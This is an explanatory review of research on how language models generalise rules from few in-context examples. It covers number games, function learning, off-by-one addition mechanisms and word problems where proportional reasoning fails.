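Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained transformers on only one doubling example, and the models always repeated that example's output. A pretrained transformer, by contrast, has already learned which rules are common.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, build on a standard theory of how such expectations combine with examples. In this theory, the probability of a task t, given a prompt with N examples, is proportional to

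π(t) · p(i | t) · p(x₁, y₁ | t) · … · p(x_N, y_N | t)

Here π(t) is how common task t was in pretraining, i is the instruction, and each (x, y) is an example. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.6 for doubling, 0.3 for adding 1 and 0.1 for always answering 2. All three rules fit (1, 2) equally well, so the pair leaves these probabilities unchanged. If the model then answers 6 for the input 3, it does so only because doubling was already the most probable rule. The pair (2, 4) fits only doubling, so it would reduce the other two probabilities to zero.

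The instruction can also favour one rule, as the wording of a school problem does. Doubling is more likely if the numbers are described as prices, and adding 1 is more likely if they are described as the ages of two sisters.

Real models follow this formula only approximately. Lampinen and colleagues describe evidence that models often use examples to recognise a familiar task instead of learning a new one. In some experiments, models still performed accurately when the examples had random answers, and in others, a list of problems without answers helped them substantially.

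### Generalising from a single number

No published study appears to have given a current model only one pair, such as 1 → 2 or 3 → 6, and asked for the output for another input. Tests on number series usually show more terms. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025), for example, used series such as 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 3, −6, 12, −24, 48, where five terms are enough to tell a constant difference from a constant ratio. The study also included random series, and mainly found that models tend to find order where there is none.

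The closest experiment uses single numbers instead of pairs. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-mini on the number game. The model saw one to four numbers from an unknown set and had to decide whether each number from 1 to 100 also belonged to the set. The researchers ran 255 sets of examples ten times each, then compared the model's answers with those of people and a Bayesian model.

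The Bayesian model starts with probabilities for rules, such as "multiples of 5", and for intervals, such as "20 to 30". It then gives more weight to small sets, because each number in a set of n numbers has a 1/n chance of being drawn at random. For example, 2 and 8 could come from the 50 even numbers up to 100 or from the six powers of two from 2 to 64. They are (50/6)², or about 69, times as likely to be drawn from the powers of two.

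When shown only the number 15, people accepted some nearby numbers and some multiples of 5, but o1-mini mostly accepted only 15. It did find a common rule for 70 and 15, and with four examples its answers matched the Bayesian model's about as closely as people's did.

A version of the Bayesian model without prior expectations matched o1-mini better than the full model did. Its distance from o1-mini was 0.42, compared with 0.56 for the full model, where 0 means identical answers. The full model matched people better, with a distance of 0.36 compared with 0.66. The version without prior expectations explains why o1-mini kept to a single number, because a set that contains only 15 gives 15 a probability of 1, while the set of 20 multiples of 5 gives it 1/20.

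This explanation doesn't apply to number pairs. Doubling, adding 1 and always answering 2 all give exactly one output for the input 1, so none of them corresponds to a smaller set. The experiment shows that a language model can tend not to generalise from one example, but not which rule its output would follow if it had to give one. The model tested was also from 2024. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B generalised even less systematically.

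### Functions with up to 49 examples

With more examples, researchers can measure what a model expects of functions in general. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, drew random functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Each has a kernel that determines how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. The researchers used a rough kernel and a smooth one:

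rough: k(δ) = s² · exp(−δ/ℓ)

smooth: k(δ) = s² · exp(−δ²/2ℓ)

Here δ is the distance between the inputs, s² is the function's variance, and ℓ, which was 1 or 8, sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. With ℓ = 8, moving the input by 0.1 lowers the correlation by about 0.012 under the rough kernel but only 0.0006 under the smooth one. Functions from the rough kernel therefore jitter over short distances.

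Akata and colleagues sampled 200 functions, with one to four inputs, for each kernel and value of ℓ. They tested Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 0 to 49 examples from one function, written as text, with random noise added to the outputs. The model then predicted the output for a new input.

The researchers compared the models' errors with those of two other methods. One was Gaussian process regression with the correct kernel, which is close to an ideal predictor because the kernel already describes the kind of function being predicted. The other copied the output of the nearest example. The models did much better than copying and generally approached the accuracy of Gaussian process regression as the number of examples grew.

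Copying is an easy baseline to beat. According to the paper, the noise had the same variance as the functions. The copied output and the output to be predicted each have their own noise, so even with an example at almost exactly the same input, copying would do no better on average than always answering zero, the mean of all the functions. The models' closeness to the ideal predictor is much stronger evidence that they were using the examples together.

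The 14-billion-parameter model had noticeably lower errors than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion model did not significantly improve on it. Akata and colleagues suggest that the gains from size diminish, though they note that three sizes are too few to confirm this. Functions of four inputs were no harder for the models than functions of one.

These functions don't show a preference for adding or doubling. After the pair (1, 2), and ignoring noise, the ideal predictor with ℓ = 8 predicts about 1.56 for the input 3 under either kernel. Its predictions approach zero for inputs further away, so it follows none of the three rules. Akata and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues that GPT-3 favoured increasing functions. That preference would count against the constant rule but wouldn't distinguish x + 1 from 2x, since both are increasing.

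### The preference for rough functions

To test whether the models' predictions favored smooth or rough functions, Akata and colleagues calculated how likely those predictions were under different kernels. For functions of one input, the predictions were most likely under the roughest kernel and least likely under the smoothest. This held for all three sizes of Qwen-3 and for models from other families. People, in contrast, tend to expect smooth functions.

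However, the comparison favours rough kernels whatever the model predicts, because they spread probability over a wider range of outputs and so penalise a miss less. Suppose a model's prediction is 0.3 away from the centre of two bell-shaped distributions, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other 0.3. The prediction is about 18 times as likely under the wider one.

Akata and colleagues confirmed the problem by scoring Gaussian processes in the same way. Even predictions made with the smooth kernel, on functions drawn from that kernel, scored as more likely under the rough one. After they corrected for the width of the distributions, the language models' predictions were in some cases more likely under smoother kernels. The predictions still fitted short values of ℓ better than long ones, which suggests a bias toward functions that change quickly. With three or four inputs, the smooth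 kernel fitted best even without the correction.

These expectations depend partly on the data and method of a model's latest training. The researchers trained a small set of added weights in the 8-billion-parameter model on smooth functions with ℓ = 8. They trained one version to reproduce correct outputs and another by reinforcement learning, with larger rewards for smaller errors. Both versions moved closer to the ideal predictor, and their predictions became more likely under smooth kernels. On rough functions, the reinforcement learning version also improved, but the version trained to reproduce outputs tended to make predictions that were less likely than the original model's.

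### Off-by-one addition

A prompt can also contradict a rule that is very familiar from pretraining. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums whose answers were all one too large, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by a new sum such as 3 + 3. A model that follows the examples answers 7 instead of 6.

The examples 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5 identify the rule as adding 1 to the true sum. The first example alone could also mean multiplying the true sum by 1.5 or always answering 3, but those rules give 6 and 3 for 2 + 2, not 5.

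The researchers tested Llama-2 7B, Mistral-v0.1 7B, Gemma-2 9B, Qwen-2.5 7B, Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 14B on 100 problems with numbers from 0 to 999. They kept the correct answer out of the examples so that the models couldn't copy it. All six models learned the task to some extent, and their accuracy rose with the number of examples. Llama-3 and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples. On single-digit sums, Gemma-2's accuracy was 33 percent with four examples and 86 percent with sixteen.

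Two examples are logically sufficient, but the models started with a strong bias towards ordinary addition. A hypothetical calculation shows how such a bias can outlast several counterexamples. Suppose a model initially assigns ordinary addition 10,000 times the probability of off-by-one addition, and each example favours off-by-one addition by a factor of only 10 because the text might contain mistakes. The two are equally likely after four examples, and off-by-one addition is 10,000 times more likely after eight. Gemma-2 also shifted towards off-by-one addition as the number of examples grew, but more slowly than in this calculation.

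Ye and colleagues also worked out how Gemma-2 produces the extra 1. They studied its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. By replacing selected signals with those from a prompt of ordinary sums, they could see which heads changed the answer. Their account has four steps:

1. At the equals sign in 1 + 1 = 3, the model's early layers have already calculated 2.
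2. At the position of the 3, one group of heads looks back to the equals sign and registers the difference between the expected and actual answers.
3. At the last equals sign, after 3 + 3, a second group looks back at the answers in the examples and contributes the added 1.
4. A final group, in the last two layers, appears to combine this with the ordinary sum to give 7.

The second group contains six main heads. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all six, Gemma-2's accuracy on off-by-one addition with 16 examples fell from 86 percent to zero, and the model answered every problem with the ordinary sum. Replacing six randomly chosen heads had little effect. Of the six main heads, one raises the probability of the next number, another lowers the probability of the previous one, and a third favours larger digits in general.

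The model had therefore kept ordinary addition and learned a correction to it from the prompt. Ye and colleagues found the same mechanism in related tasks, including adding other constants, shifting letters along the alphabet and adding in base 8. None of these tasks requires multiplying the sum, so the study doesn't show whether models would learn "double the sum" more or less easily than "add 1".

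### Ambiguous and identifying examples

The theory that Tong and colleagues use also predicts how much an additional example should help. If the pretraining texts included the task, the gap between the model's prediction and the correct one is eventually at most

β · e^(−αN) + ε

where N is the number of examples and ε is the model's own departure from the theory. The rate α depends on how well the examples separate the correct task from its closest competitor. For doubling and adding 1, copies of (1, 2) give an α of zero. If one example in ten separates the two rules, α is a tenth of what it would be if every example did, and the model needs about ten times as many.

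Tong and colleagues illustrate this with capitals. The examples "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fit both the capital and the largest city, which give different answers for the United States. The examples "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rule out the capital.

In their experiment, the model received a country and had to name the sport associated with it. Identifying examples paired a country with a distinctive national or traditional sport. In ambiguous examples, several rules could explain the pairing. The table gives the accuracy with eight examples of each kind.

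| Model | Ambiguous examples (%) | Identifying examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.4 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 20.2 | 60.2 |

Better examples raised accuracy by about 40 points, while using a model with nearly eight times as many weights raised it by only about 4. A model that consistently named each country's most popular sport could be following a rule that fits the ambiguous examples and still be marked wrong, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that those examples confused the models. The experiment also involved no numbers, so it supports the general point about diagnostic examples but doesn't show which numerical rule a model would choose.

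*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on the language model, describes an even simpler case. An unclearly worded question in Russian was meant to ask how long crows incubate their eggs. Without examples, the model gave the number of eggs in a clutch. With one example it gave the breeding season, and with two it gave the incubation time. This is a single illustration, but it shows that one example can change a model's interpretation without leading it to the intended one.

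In another experiment, Tong and colleagues showed Qwen3-235B-A22B three-digit sums written with a multiplication sign, as if 123 × 456 were 579. They tracked the probability of each digit of a correct sum as the number of examples increased from 1 to 50. These probabilities changed sharply with each new example at first, then became steadier. When the sign varied at random between ×, / and −, large jumps continued even after many examples. The model could therefore learn to add when it saw a multiplication sign, provided the prompt used the sign consistently.

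### Scores on standard word problems

Word problems supply context that a bare pair of numbers lacks. In an earlier review, *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*, Davis found that no AI system at the time could reliably solve problems combining elementary mathematics with common sense.

In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) tested five OpenAI models on 287 problems, five times each. Standard problems require only arithmetic with the given numbers. In problematic ones, that arithmetic gives an unrealistic or meaningless answer. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers on three collections. GSM8k is a widely used set of school problems, nearly all standard. The mathematics education problems are also mostly standard and include items from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds.

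| Model | GSM8k | Mathematics education | Classical problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 79.2 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 84.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| o3 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 80.0 |

o3 answered every standard problem correctly. The scores don't separate proportional problems from others, but because o3 made no errors, it can't have wrongly added in any standard problem that called for a ratio. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and later models may do better on the problematic ones.

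Memiş (2025), in *Examining the potential and pitfalls of AI in problem solving*, tested three chatbots on 14 proportional reasoning problems that students often get wrong. In September 2024, ChatGPT-4 answered 10 correctly, Gemini 8 and Copilot 7. All three solved the plain proportion x : 4 = 20 : 35 and identified the sweetest of three cups of sugared water. None identified the cheaper of two washing powders, although one was cheaper both by weight and per wash. Memiş asked each question only once, so the sample is small, and the chatbots are now old.

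### Ratios where none holds

Some of Memiş's problems look proportional but aren't. In these, using a ratio is the mistake, the opposite of adding where one should multiply.

| Problem | Correct answer | Answer from a ratio | Chatbots that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runners have the same speed. One has run 4 laps when the other has run 2. How many has the first run when the second has run 6? | 8 | 12 | none |
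| Bert is 2 and Lies is 6. How old is Lies when Bert is 12? | 16 | 36 | ChatGPT-4 |
| A 12-metre locomotive with 4 carriages makes a train of 52 metres. How long is it with 8 carriages? | 92 | 104 | all three |
| Five people play a piece of music in 10 minutes. How long do ten people take? | 10 | 20 | ChatGPT-4, Gemini |

On the runners problem, all three chatbots treated the first runner as twice as fast, although the problem states that the speeds are equal. Degrande and colleagues discuss the same mistake in children. But the chatbots didn't use a ratio on every problem. For example, all three kept the locomotive's length fixed, and two recognised that a larger group doesn't take longer to play a piece.

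A model can use the right rule and still give a wrong answer. Memiş reports that Gemini once reasoned correctly but calculated 12 + 4 as 22. This was probably on the ages problem, where adding 4 is the right method.

In another of their classical problems, Strohmaier and colleagues give a swimmer's 50-metre record as 54 seconds and ask for the time over 200 metres. Multiplying by four gives 216 seconds, but nobody keeps up a record sprint over four times the distance. This is the same mistake as multiplying a runner's 100-metre time by ten to get the time for a kilometre. The published percentages cover whole groups of problems, so they don't show how often the models made this mistake.

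Another problem is to work out how many 1.5-metre pieces of rope someone must tie together to stretch between poles 12 metres apart. Dividing gives 8, but the knots use up some of the rope. Only one of the 25 answers, from GPT-5, was acceptable. The models did better across all problems of this kind, with the share of answers that took the real situation into account rising from 47 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo to 85 percent for o3. For example, o3 answered that Christmas card sales in the three months after December would be about zero.

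### The right rule or the usual rule

Models may do so well on standard ratio problems because broad training data has taught them to work out which rule fits a situation, or because it has taught them which rule usually goes with a familiar kind of question. Strohmaier and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that language models predict text without building a picture of the situation, and so apply the usual arithmetic unless something prevents it.

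That argument from how the models work is too strong, since it doesn't explain why o3 can handle 85 percent of the contextual problems. The researchers also told the model before every question that it was solving a mathematical word problem. A model might therefore multiply the swimmer's time because a school exercise seems to call for it, as children sometimes do. Strohmaier and colleagues expect that training or prompting models to consider the real situation would improve their scores.

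Strohmaier and colleagues' other evidence is more persuasive. They cite an earlier study by Patel and colleagues in which AI models correctly answered 60 to 80 percent of the problems in two collections after the question had been removed, so the models must have relied on what such problems usually ask. Strohmaier's team also found that standard problems dominate the collections in 213 studies of language models, so models have rarely needed to learn when the usual method fails.

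Results on problems with no meaningful answer support the same conclusion. In one classic example, the solver must work out a ship captain's age from the numbers of sheep and goats on board. The models often declined to answer well-known problems of this type but frequently missed less obvious flaws, and o3 simply calculated an answer to 29 percent of all the meaningless problems. A model could have learned to recognize the famous trick questions as a type, so correct answers to problems published decades ago are weak evidence that it checks whether a rule applies.

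Strohmaier and colleagues rewrote the 20 PISA problems with different stories, and o3 solved all of them too. This makes it unlikely that the model had only memorised the published answers. But the rewritten problems required the same mathematics as the originals, so o3 could have solved them by recognising the type of problem.

A better test would keep the numbers and nearly all the wording but change the fact that determines the rule. In the runners problem, the two could run at the same speed but start at different times, which gives 8 laps, or start together with one running twice as fast, which gives 12. A model that relied on the usual rule would give the same answer to both versions. Neither Memiş nor Strohmaier and colleagues tested such matched pairs.
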